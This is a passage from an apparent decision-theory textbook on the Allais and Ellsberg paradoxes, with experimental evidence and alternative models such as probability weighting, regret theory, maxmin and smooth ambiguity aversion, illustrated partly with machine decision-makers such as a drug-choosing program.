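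Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two methods avoids this. At each step the person tells the machine to trade the feature that matters most against the one that matters least, and the machine holds everything else constant. In their model this leads to the best possible state. But somebody has to know all the features to pick the right two, and the machine has to hold constant things that nobody has described to it. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by penalising any large change to the world. This doesn't require a list of features, but it also discourages large changes that people would welcome.

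## The Allais choices: when people break the independence axiom

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage two questions about money, and Savage's first answers broke his own theory. In the usual modern version, the first question is a choice between gambles A and B, and the second is a choice between C and D:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
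|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A, because they don't want to put a sure million at risk. They then choose D, because 10% and 11% are almost the same chance and $5 million is a much better prize. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function allows both. With u for utility,

EU(A) − EU(B) = u($1m) − [0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.01 × u($0)]
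= 0.11 × u($1m) − 0.10 × u($5m) − 0.01 × u($0)

EU(C) − EU(D) = [0.11 × u($1m) + 0.89 × u($0)] − [0.10 × u($5m) + 0.90 × u($0)]
= 0.11 × u($1m) − 0.10 × u($5m) − 0.01 × u($0)

The two differences in expected utility are equal, so the person should choose A and C if they are positive, and B and D if they are negative. Being more cautious about money doesn't explain choosing A and D, because it changes both differences equally. That choice violates independence because the two pairs differ only in an 89% chance that both gambles in a pair share, which yields $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

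Allais gave a second example, of what is now called the common-ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky later restated it with smaller numbers. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utilities in the first choice are u($3,000) and 0.8 × u($4,000), and those in the second are a quarter of each.

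### How many people choose this way

Early experiments simply put Allais's questions to people without paying them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of the 29 people in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky chose A and D. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper *Prospect Theory* used sums that their Israeli participants could more easily imagine, since 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a month's income for a family:

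| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble | Chose the safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais type, first pair (72 people) | 2,400 for sure | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% of 2,400, 1% of nothing | 82% |
| Allais type, second pair | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% |
| Common ratio, first pair (95 people) | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| Common ratio, second pair | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |

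In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Both effects appeared in every country. But across all questions and countries, 77% of the results were weaker than the originals. In the second common-ratio pair, people now split almost evenly.

Nilsson and Juslin, in *Replications will not help*, object that we can learn little about any one person from averages like these, because individuals typically show little more than half the violations that prospect theory predicts. The replication's own data fit this objection. About 44% of people's paired choices were consistent with expected utility, and 47% were consistent only with prospect theory.

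The effect also depends heavily on how experimenters ask the question. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko collected 83 experiments in which 9,152 participants answered both questions. Three of the studies show how much can change. John Conlisk (1989) displayed the same gambles either as plain probabilities or in three steps. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) varied the prizes and whether they paid them, in a representative sample of the Dutch population. Chris Starmer (1992) divided the probabilities differently. The prizes in the table are in 2010 dollars, and the "reverse pattern" is choosing B and C.

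| Experiment | People | Top prize | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, plain probabilities | 236 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, three steps | 212 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller | 401 | $5.7 million, imaginary | 34% | 15% |
| Huck and Müller | 501 | $28, imaginary | 15% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller | 524 | $28, real | 19% | 7% |
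| Starmer | 124 | $17, real | 9% | 27% |

Experiments with huge prizes rarely pay them out, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of payment. Huck and Müller's results suggest that the stakes matter more, since paying the $28 made little difference. Across all 83 experiments, real payment reduced the Allais pattern by about 10 percentage points, but this could be chance, given that experiments by the same team tend to be similar. The display had a clearer effect, as showing plain probabilities increased the pattern by about 13 points compared with using several stages or frequencies.

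Starmer's result is the hardest to explain by a simple love of certainty. Allais's gamble B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to nothing. Starmer's version took 20 points and divided them evenly. The second pair was a 20% chance of about $7 against a 10% chance of $17, so the two probabilities were easy to tell apart. In this experiment, as in others with an even split, more people chose B and C than A and D.

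The common-ratio effect is somewhat more reliable. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found it in 59% of 143 experimental designs, no clear effect in 30%, and the reverse in about 10%. The effect gets stronger as the chances in the second pair get smaller. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larsson, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, 7 of 18 people showed the effect when the second pair's chances were three quarters of the first pair's, and 12 of 17 did when they were a twentieth. Playing the gambles many times instead of once weakened the effect but didn't remove it in seven studies with 2,391 people, reported in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016).

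### Preference or error

Random mistakes could explain some of the common-ratio effect. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the sure $3,000, but a fifth of them choose the other option by mistake. In the second pair, the gap in expected utility is only a quarter as large, so mistakes should be more common. In one standard model of error, the share choosing the safer gamble would fall from 80% to 59%, which an experimenter might take for a change in preference. But if everyone prefers the safer gamble, error alone can't push the share choosing it below 50%, and in the 1979 experiment it fell to 35%.

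In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by having 900 people put values on gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference for breaking the axiom. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) replied with a stricter test for choices, one that random error, as usually modeled, can't bias. They found that the effect remains very common in existing data. The two groups disagree about how to measure a preference, so more data of the same kind may not settle the dispute.

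### Probability weighting

The best-known explanation is that people don't treat probabilities as they stand. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula in 1992 for the weight a person gives to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, every weight equals its probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which gives a 1% probability a weight of 5.5%, 10% a weight of 18.6%, 11% a weight of 19.5%, 50% a weight of 42%, 80% a weight of 61% and 99% a weight of 91%. The curve is steep near 0, flatter in the middle and steep again near 1. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found this general shape on average.

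Putting w(p) in place of p in the formula for expected utility gives absurd results. In a gamble with ten equally likely prizes between $90 and $99, each prize would get a weight of 0.186, so the weights would add up to 1.86 and the gamble would rank above a sure $100. The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 with what economists now call rank-dependent utility. To calculate it, we start with the utility of the worst outcome. We then go up through the better outcomes in order, and at each step add the gain in utility multiplied by the weight of the chance of doing at least that well.

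Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.3. Then

A = 1

B = w(0.99) × 1 + w(0.10) × 0.3 = 0.91 + 0.06 = 0.97

C = w(0.11) × 1 = 0.20

D = w(0.10) × 1.3 = 0.24

and the person chooses A and D. With unweighted probabilities, B would be worth 1.02 and D 0.13, so they would choose B and D. The 1% chance of nothing in gamble B counts as about 9%, because it is the difference between certainty and near-certainty. The difference between 11% and 10% counts as less than one point.

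The same formula explains the common-ratio effect. An 80% chance of $4,000 has a weight of 0.61, so the formula predicts that people will choose the sure $3,000 unless they value $4,000 at least 1.65 times as much. In the second pair, the weights are 0.26 for the $4,000 gamble and 0.29 for the $3,000 gamble, so it predicts that people will choose the $4,000 gamble if they value its prize more than 1.12 times as much.

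For Allais's own gambles, though, the explanation works only if $5 million is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. The curve for money that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in the same paper makes it worth 4.1 times as much, and with that curve their formula selects B. The formula also can't explain Starmer's result, because with these weights no utility function leads to choosing the gamble in his first pair and the safer option in the second. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) mapped the two effects over a wider range of gambles and also found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility can explain.

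Weighting also affects the utilities we measure. We inferred from the traveller's choice between holidays that Bangkok's utility was 0.75, but if the traveller weights probabilities by this formula, the correct figure is 0.57.

### Savage's second thoughts

Savage had chosen A and D too, though in his version the prizes were half as large. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he explains how he changed his mind. He imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

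| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. So the choice matters only if one of the first 11 tickets is drawn, and for those tickets choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Savage asked himself whether he would rather have the sure prize or ten chances in 11 of the larger one. He preferred the sure prize, so he kept A and changed his other choice from D to C, which he thought corrected an error.

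The table is persuasive, but it leads the reader to compare the gambles one ticket at a time. Someone who chose A because it guarantees a million cares about the whole row, and no single column shows that guarantee. Savage's argument therefore assumes that a gamble is worth no more than the sum of what it offers in each column, which his critic denies. Conlisk's three-step display also makes the shared part easier to see, and it removed most of the Allais pattern, but a change in people's answers doesn't show that the new answers are better.

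### Adding regret to the outcomes

Another response is to keep expected utility and say that the table describes the outcomes badly. Getting nothing from B means having turned down a sure million, which may be much worse than ordinary bad luck. If the utility of "nothing, after turning down a million" is low enough, A is better than B, and the person can choose both A and D without violating the rule.

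Because this outcome has only a 1% chance, it has to be very bad. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.3, B's expected utility is 0.02 higher than A's before we add any regret. For A to have the higher expected utility, regret must lower the utility of that outcome below −2, making it more than twice as bad as the million is good. Less regret would be enough for a person who values $5 million only a little more than $1 million.

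The regret explanation also has a problem when the gambles use Savage's tickets. A person who chose D and drew ticket 1 gets nothing and knows that C would have paid a million, so they have as much to regret as a person who chose B and drew the same ticket. If regret is strong enough to make A better than B, it also makes C better than D.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the difference is frustration, since getting nothing is much harder to take when it had a 1% chance than when it had a 90% chance. It also describes a person near death whose children will receive the money and never learn about the gamble. Nobody will feel frustrated, but the person may still prefer a predictable result. To account for that preference, the outcome would have to include something like "took an avoidable risk".

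Sometimes redescribing the outcomes is clearly right. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either child, even though only one child will get the treat either way. Her preference makes sense because she cares about fairness, and a list of outcomes that leaves fairness out is incomplete.

But if we may add anything to the outcomes, every behaviour again maximises some utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that we usually have independent evidence about what people want. For instance, we know that players at a world chess championship want to win, so we can tell when they play badly. This works for chess, but we have much less evidence about how strongly people dislike avoidable risk, apart from the choices we were trying to explain.

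According to the textbook, this defence has a further problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure the utility of an outcome by putting it into gambles, but an outcome such as "Abbie got the treat without any use of chance" can't be the prize in a gamble. Anyone who defends the rule in this way loses the standard method of measuring utilities, and with it the standard argument for the rule.

### Utility that depends on what would have happened

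Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, makes redescription more precise. A person's utility depends on what they get and on what the other option would have paid. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, generalise this idea and use a formula of Bell's to explain the common-ratio effect. If y is the money the person gets and z is what the other gamble would have paid,

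utility = y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z))

where λ controls the strength of regret. Suppose the results of the two gambles are independent. In the second pair, someone who chooses the 25% chance of $3,000 has a 15% chance of getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000. Someone who chooses the 20% chance of $4,000 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other would have paid $3,000. The formula makes regret grow so fast that the first possibility is worse, and the person chooses the $4,000 gamble. In the first pair, only the person who gambles can end up with nothing, so the sure $3,000 is better.

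If λ is 0.003, as Koch and colleagues suggest, missing out on an extra $1,000 is as bad as losing $19, but missing out on $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. It is hard to believe that anyone feels that much regret, so the example shows only that regret can produce these choices in principle.

The formula also depends on how the gambles are linked. If one set of tickets decides both gambles, as in Savage's table, tickets 12 to 100 cause no regret and the formula can't produce the choice of A and D. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested this influence in *Risk and Rationality* by asking both of Allais's kinds of question and varying how the two gambles' payoffs were linked. They found that people's choices depended on both probability weighting and comparisons between the options.

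Koch and colleagues prove that preferences based on such utilities can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They define an outcome as the chosen option together with what every option would have yielded. "Nothing, when the other gamble paid $4,000" and "nothing, when the other gamble also paid nothing" are then different outcomes. Under this definition, the common-ratio choices don't break independence, because the second pair of gambles is no longer the first pair mixed with a common outcome.

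The tradeoff is that choices can be inconsistent when gambles are described in the usual way, by their payoffs and probabilities. Suppose a person always chooses whichever of two gambles is more likely to pay more. Gamble a pays $2, $4 or $9, gamble b pays $1, $6 or $8, and gamble c pays $3, $5 or $7, each with a chance of one third. The chance of paying more is five in nine for a against b, for b against c, and for c against a, so the person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. Koch and colleagues reply that the choice between a and b and the choice between a and c happen in different situations, so there is no circle. But a dealer who offered one trade at a time could still collect a fee for each, as the dean did from the job candidate.

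A person can avoid the circle by judging every gamble against one fixed list of options, including those they can't choose at the moment. Their preference between two gambles may then change because a third gamble on the list has changed, even though it isn't on offer.

This kind of utility is also hard to use with real data. A doctor can see what happened to a patient who took a drug, but not what would have happened to that patient without it. Koch and colleagues show that the expected utility can always be estimated from observed results only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. But with only two options, as in each of Allais's pairs, such a function always leads to the same choices as some standard utility function.

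It also does not always save the most lives. In an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025), a person must play Russian roulette with either a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. If a life that only the safer option would save counts half as much as one that only the more dangerous option would save, and the two options' outcomes are independent, the person should choose the more dangerous option. Koch and colleagues accept that this is absurd for roulette but argue that the same numbers could make sense for a judge who cares more about the harm that imposing bail causes than about the crimes it prevents.

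### Weighting by rank and refusing to compare

In a 2013 book also called *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends the choice of A and D without adding anything to the outcomes. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has the same form as rank-dependent utility, but its function r(p) expresses how much the agent cares about a chance of doing better, compared with what the gamble guarantees. It need not involve any misjudgement of probability. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². With the same utilities as before, B is then worth 0.980 + 0.003 = 0.983, less than the sure million's 1, and D is worth 0.0130, more than C's 0.0121.

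The theory separates caution from the value of money, which expected utility cannot do. But it violates independence, so the dealer who gets paid for not offering a million dollars can exploit someone who follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) says defenders of such theories reply to arguments of this kind either that following their rule doesn't lead to being exploited or that being exploited in this way is acceptable.

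Thoma and Weisberg, in *Risk Writ Large* (2017), raise a more damaging objection. Buchak's theory is about a person's prospects as a whole, which are never certain. Someone who takes the million may still fall ill or lose the money, so A doesn't guarantee much. They show that under one natural way of including this uncertainty, the agent in Buchak's book becomes risk-seeking in Allais's choices. Savage's problem with small worlds therefore affects his critics too, because the reason for treating A as special disappears once we consider the rest of the person's life.

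The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (1986), gives up completeness instead. A and B have equal expected utility when $5 million is worth 1.1 times as much as $1 million, and so do C and D. A person who can't say whether $5 million is worth more or less than that can't rank the options in either pair by expected utility. Levi allows them to use a second test, such as comparing the worst outcomes. A does better than B on this test because it can't pay less than $1 million. C and D tie because both may pay nothing, so the person is free to choose D.

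This makes the choices permissible, but it doesn't explain why so many people prefer D. A person using this second test would refuse to pay even $1 to get D instead of C, because D's worst outcome would then be a loss of $1. People who choose D for its much larger prize would presumably pay more than that.

### Whether people change their minds

If people regard these choices as mistakes, they should want to correct them once they see the conflict, as Savage did. Slovic and Tversky gave their participants written arguments for both sides, and many still broke the axiom afterwards. In a more careful experiment, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey, and gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully. The participants then chose between gambles and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule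 they had picked. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to fit.

This seems to support Savage, but people can't reveal much by correcting their choices to fit a rule they never wanted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) changed the procedure to account for such people. The share of participants who initially picked a rule ranged from about 40% to more than 80%, depending on the rule. One of the rules was branch independence, a version of the independence axiom. Across all the rules, roughly 60% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility. Another 25% broke a rule in a way that had a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional.

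So some people who break the axioms want help and others would resent it. Their choices alone don't show who wants help, and other signs of a mistake disagree. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for finding risky choices that a person could improve. The first looks for a specific misunderstanding, the second measures how confident people are, and the third checks whether they show the same pattern in a related task where it is objectively wrong. The three methods picked out different choices as improvable. An adviser would therefore overrule some people by correcting every Allais choice, but correcting none would leave others with choices they would want to change.

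## The Ellsberg urns: when people avoid unknown probabilities

Allais stated the exact probabilities in his gambles, but most decisions come without stated probabilities. Under Savage's theory this should make no difference, because an agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it had a probability for every event. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to.

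His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet on | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 in the first pair and 2/3 in the second.

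If such a person gives the three colours the probabilities r, b and y, the first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The person's utility for money can't explain the choices, since all four bets have the same two prizes. Probability weighting can't explain them either, because for anyone who prefers a larger chance of $100 to a smaller one, r would still have to be both larger and smaller than b.

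### The sure-thing principle

The axiom that these choices break is Savage's sure-thing principle. Let E be an event, and let fEh be an act that has the same outcomes as f if E happens and the same outcomes as h if it doesn't. Then for any acts f, g, h and h′,

fEh ≿ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≿ gEh′

In words, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever E doesn't happen, changing those shared outcomes must not change the preference between them.

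Here E is the event that the ball is not yellow. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If they both paid $100 on yellow instead, they would become the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Someone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

Independence is similar to the sure-thing principle, but it applies to gambles whose probabilities are already given, while the sure-thing principle is stated only in terms of events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sure-thing principle is the main reason that the probabilities in Savage's theorem add up, so that the probability of "black or yellow" is the probability of black plus the probability of yellow. The proof later uses the principle to derive independence as well. Ellsberg's choices, unlike Allais's, are incompatible with having ordinary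 probabilities for everything. An agent can also obey independence for every gamble with known odds and still avoid the bet on black.

Ellsberg asked leading theorists to make these choices, then let them reconsider to see whether they would stand by their answers. Paul Samuelson followed the axioms. Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey, who had both helped to clarify the independence axiom, broke them cheerfully. Savage also broke his own axioms and did not change his mind, although he had corrected his answers to Allais's questions.

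### How common the aversion is

Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and economists call the preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. Most experiments have used even chances of winning money. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested a wider range of chances with 501 people. Each participant picked a colour before hearing the rules, then chose between a bag of 100 chips with known contents and one with unknown contents. The unknown bag held up to two colours when the known bag offered a 50% chance of winning, and up to ten when it offered 10%. In a second task, the researchers looked for the known chance that each person found as good as the unknown bag, and they counted people as neutral if their answers were consistent with indifference.

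| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Neutral in the second task | Chose the unknown bag, leaving out neutral people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 63% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 28% |

Ambiguity aversion appeared in the first row, which is the usual experiment, but even there it was mild. The median person found the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance of winning. Among people who weren't neutral, most preferred the unknown bag when the chance of winning was small and when the chance of losing was 50%.

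These last percentages come from only 17 to 26 people per bet. The result for small losses is puzzling because 39 of the 48 people counted as neutral had chosen the unknown bag, whereas indifferent people should split about evenly.

*The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022) found a similar effect of likelihood in a larger study outside the laboratory. Almost 2,200 Dutch adults chose between a bet that paid €20 if a given stock market event happened and a wheel of fortune that paid €20 with a known probability. On average, they avoided ambiguity when the market event was likely and preferred it when the event was unlikely. The researchers sorted them into four groups, each with 20–30% of the sample. One group came close to maximising expected utility, one was averse to ambiguity, one slightly liked it, and one chose too erratically to classify.

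The group closest to expected utility was the best educated and held the riskiest investments, while the averse group took the least risk. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a review by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, reports mixed results from other attempts to link ambiguity attitudes with behaviour outside the laboratory.

Camerer and Weber, in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, reviewed evidence that people prefer to bet on events they know more about, even when they think less familiar events are equally likely. For instance, someone might bet on a tennis match between two players they know to be evenly matched, but refuse the same bet on two players they have never heard of.

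Much of the aversion to vague bets may come from comparing them with clear ones. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that the aversion seemed to disappear when each person judged only one of the two bets. This is a problem for the view that the aversion is a considered response to thin evidence, since the evidence is just as thin when people judge the vague bet alone.

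### The link with compound gambles

An unknown urn resembles a gamble in two stages, in which chance first decides the contents and then the ball. People who dislike such an urn might simply be failing to multiply the probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with 142 people and four urns of ten balls:

1. Five balls are red and five are black.
2. The numbers of red and black balls are unknown.
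3. A ticket drawn from 11, numbered 0 to 10, decides how many balls are red.
4. A ticket drawn from two decides whether all the balls are red or all are black.

The first, third and fourth urns offer the same 50% chance of winning. Participants bet on a colour from each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 23 people who gave these three urns the same price, 22 also gave that price to the unknown urn. Of the 114 who priced the unknown urn differently from the first, 113 did not give the other three urns the same price.

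This almost perfect match suggests that ambiguity aversion is a mistake in handling compound odds. But a person who names slightly inconsistent prices will fail both tests, so careless answers could account for part of the match.

*Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link. Most of its ambiguity-neutral participants valued compound gambles differently from simple ones with the same odds. Almost a quarter of those who handled compound gambles correctly were not neutral towards ambiguity, and all of these were students at an elite engineering school, who presumably could do the arithmetic. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found that most participants correctly reduced compound odds to simple ones when the odds were known and simple enough. So poor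 arithmetic is probably only part of the explanation.

### Maxmin expected utility

A rule that allows Ellsberg's choices has to do without a single probability for each colour. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that it takes seriously. It calculates the expected utility of an act under each distribution, values the act at the lowest result, and chooses the act with the highest value:

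V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

where s runs over the states of the world. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

For the three-colour urn, let C contain every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and black has a probability b between 0 and 2/3. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has 0, the values are:

| Bet on | Expected utility | Worst case | Value |
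|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | The same for every b | 1/3 |
| Black | b | No black balls | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | No yellow balls | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | The same for every b | 2/3 |

The agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, and prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". It can hold both preferences because it uses a different probability distribution for each bet. It assumes the worst case each time, which is that there are no black balls when the bet is on black and no yellow balls when the bet is on "red or yellow".

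With this set the agent is far more cautious than most people, since it would rather have a known 1% chance of $100 than the bet on black. Ellsberg thought people act as if the worst were only somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the best estimate (weight ρ) and the worst expected utility (weight 1 − ρ). If the best estimate is that each colour has a probability of 1/3 and ρ is 0.9, the bet on black is worth 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3, and "red or yellow" is worth 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63. Both are slightly worse than their alternatives, so the agent still makes the usual choices. Another variant averages the worst and best cases, and can also describe people who prefer the unknown urn.

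### The smooth model

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model that takes account of every distribution, including those between the extremes. The agent gives each distribution P a weight μ(P) for how plausible it is, and values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × Φ(EU_P(f))

where EU_P(f) is the act's expected utility under P. If Φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected utility. If Φ is concave, low expected utilities count for more and the agent avoids ambiguity, just as a concave utility function makes it avoid risk.

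Suppose the agent thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and Φ is the square root. The bet on black has an expected utility of 2/3 if they are black and 0 if they are yellow, so its value is ½ × √(2/3) + ½ × √0 = 0.41. This is as good as a known 17% chance of winning, so the agent prefers red, which has a 33% chance. The bet on "red or yellow" is as good as a known 62% chance, so the agent prefers "black or yellow", which has a 67% chance.

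### Whether avoiding ambiguity is a mistake

Many people don't regard avoiding unknown probabilities as a mistake. In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against the axioms they had violated. The executives tended to correct choices that violated transitivity, but were much more likely to keep the choices that violated the axioms in Ellsberg's and Allais's problems.

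One argument for avoiding unknown probabilities is that the evidence may be too thin to support a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to justify a probability of exactly 0.37, or any other number, that the next item will be toothpaste.

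This is a good argument against claiming to have a precise belief, but it doesn't show that an agent should prepare for the worst. Ellsberg thought that the minority who preferred the ambiguous bets were just as reasonable. And nothing in the urn example favours black over yellow, which is a reason to act as if each had a probability of 1/3.

Raiffa objected to the usual choices by adding a coin toss. The first ticket is a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if tails. The second is a bet on black if heads and on "red or yellow" if tails. Someone with the usual preferences prefers the first ticket however the coin lands. Yet both tickets have exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn. If b is the chance of drawing black, the second ticket's chance of winning is ½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½.

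Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem, and it does, because the agent can use it to hedge against the unknown proportion. The same kind of hedge can hide ambiguity aversion in experiments that pay for one randomly chosen decision. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the ambiguity-averse participants seemed to treat all their decisions as one combined gamble.

But with the coin, a maxmin agent's preferences can also conflict over time. Before the toss, an agent that considers each ticket as a whole is indifferent between them. If it takes the second ticket and the coin lands heads, it has a bet on black but would now prefer one on red.

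This kind of conflict can cost the agent money. Suppose it chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then someone tells it that the ball isn't yellow. The agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black now lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1. The agent now prefers red, so it pays a small fee to swap. If it had chosen "red or yellow" at the start, it would have had the same result without the fee.

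If the agent foresees the swap, it will pay not to hear the announcement. Keeping "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 to it, but hearing the news and then swapping is worth only 1/3. An agent with a single probability distribution would never pay to avoid free information it could ignore. Like the lottery-ticket owner who plans to turn down the million, the maxmin agent could avoid the problem by committing to its original bet.

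Maxmin can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons on each of ten turns. The first wins a prize half the time. The second is untested and wins either always or never. A machine that thinks these equally likely should try the second button once and keep pressing it if it wins. This brings an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4.5 = 7.25 prizes, against 5 from the first button alone. A maxmin machine considers only the case in which the second button never wins. In that case, trying it lowers the average from 5 prizes to 4.5, so the machine never tries it and never learns whether it wins. A smooth machine with a square-root Φ values trying the second button at about 7 prizes, so it does try it.

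### A machine with poor estimates

Suppose a medical program has to choose between an old drug that cures 60% of patients and a new one with little data behind it. Its best estimate for the new drug is 65%, but any cure rate from 40% to 90% is plausible. If a cure has a utility of 1 and no cure has 0, the old drug is worth 0.60, and the rules differ over the new one:

| Rule | Value of the new drug | Choice |
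|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with the best estimate | 0.65 | New |
| Maxmin | 0.40 | Old |
| Ellsberg's rule, ρ = 0.5 | 0.525 | Old |
| Smooth model, square-root Φ, rates of 40% and 90% equally likely | As good as a known 0.625 | New |
| Levi's rule, which permits any act that is best under some distribution in the set | 0.40 to 0.90 | Either |

For one patient, expected utility treats the 65% as if thousands of trials supported it. Under this rule, the thin evidence matters only when there is something to learn, and then it is a reason to try the new drug on some patients. Under maxmin, the program would keep prescribing the old drug to everyone. Under Ellsberg's rule, it would switch to the new drug once its confidence in the estimate passed 0.8. Levi's rule leaves the choice open, so a designer could have the program refer such cases to a doctor.

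The cautious rules also need a way to narrow the range of cure rates as data come in. If the program discards only the rates that the data make impossible, 40% will stay in the range after any mixture of successes and failures, and maxmin will never change its choice. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that an agent should apply maxmin only to distributions that are reliable enough given its information, but somebody then has to set the threshold for reliability. If the program wrongly narrowed the range to between 61% and 69%, even maxmin would choose the new drug, so a cautious rule gives little protection when the program is overconfident about its range.

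## The disease problem: when wording changes the choice

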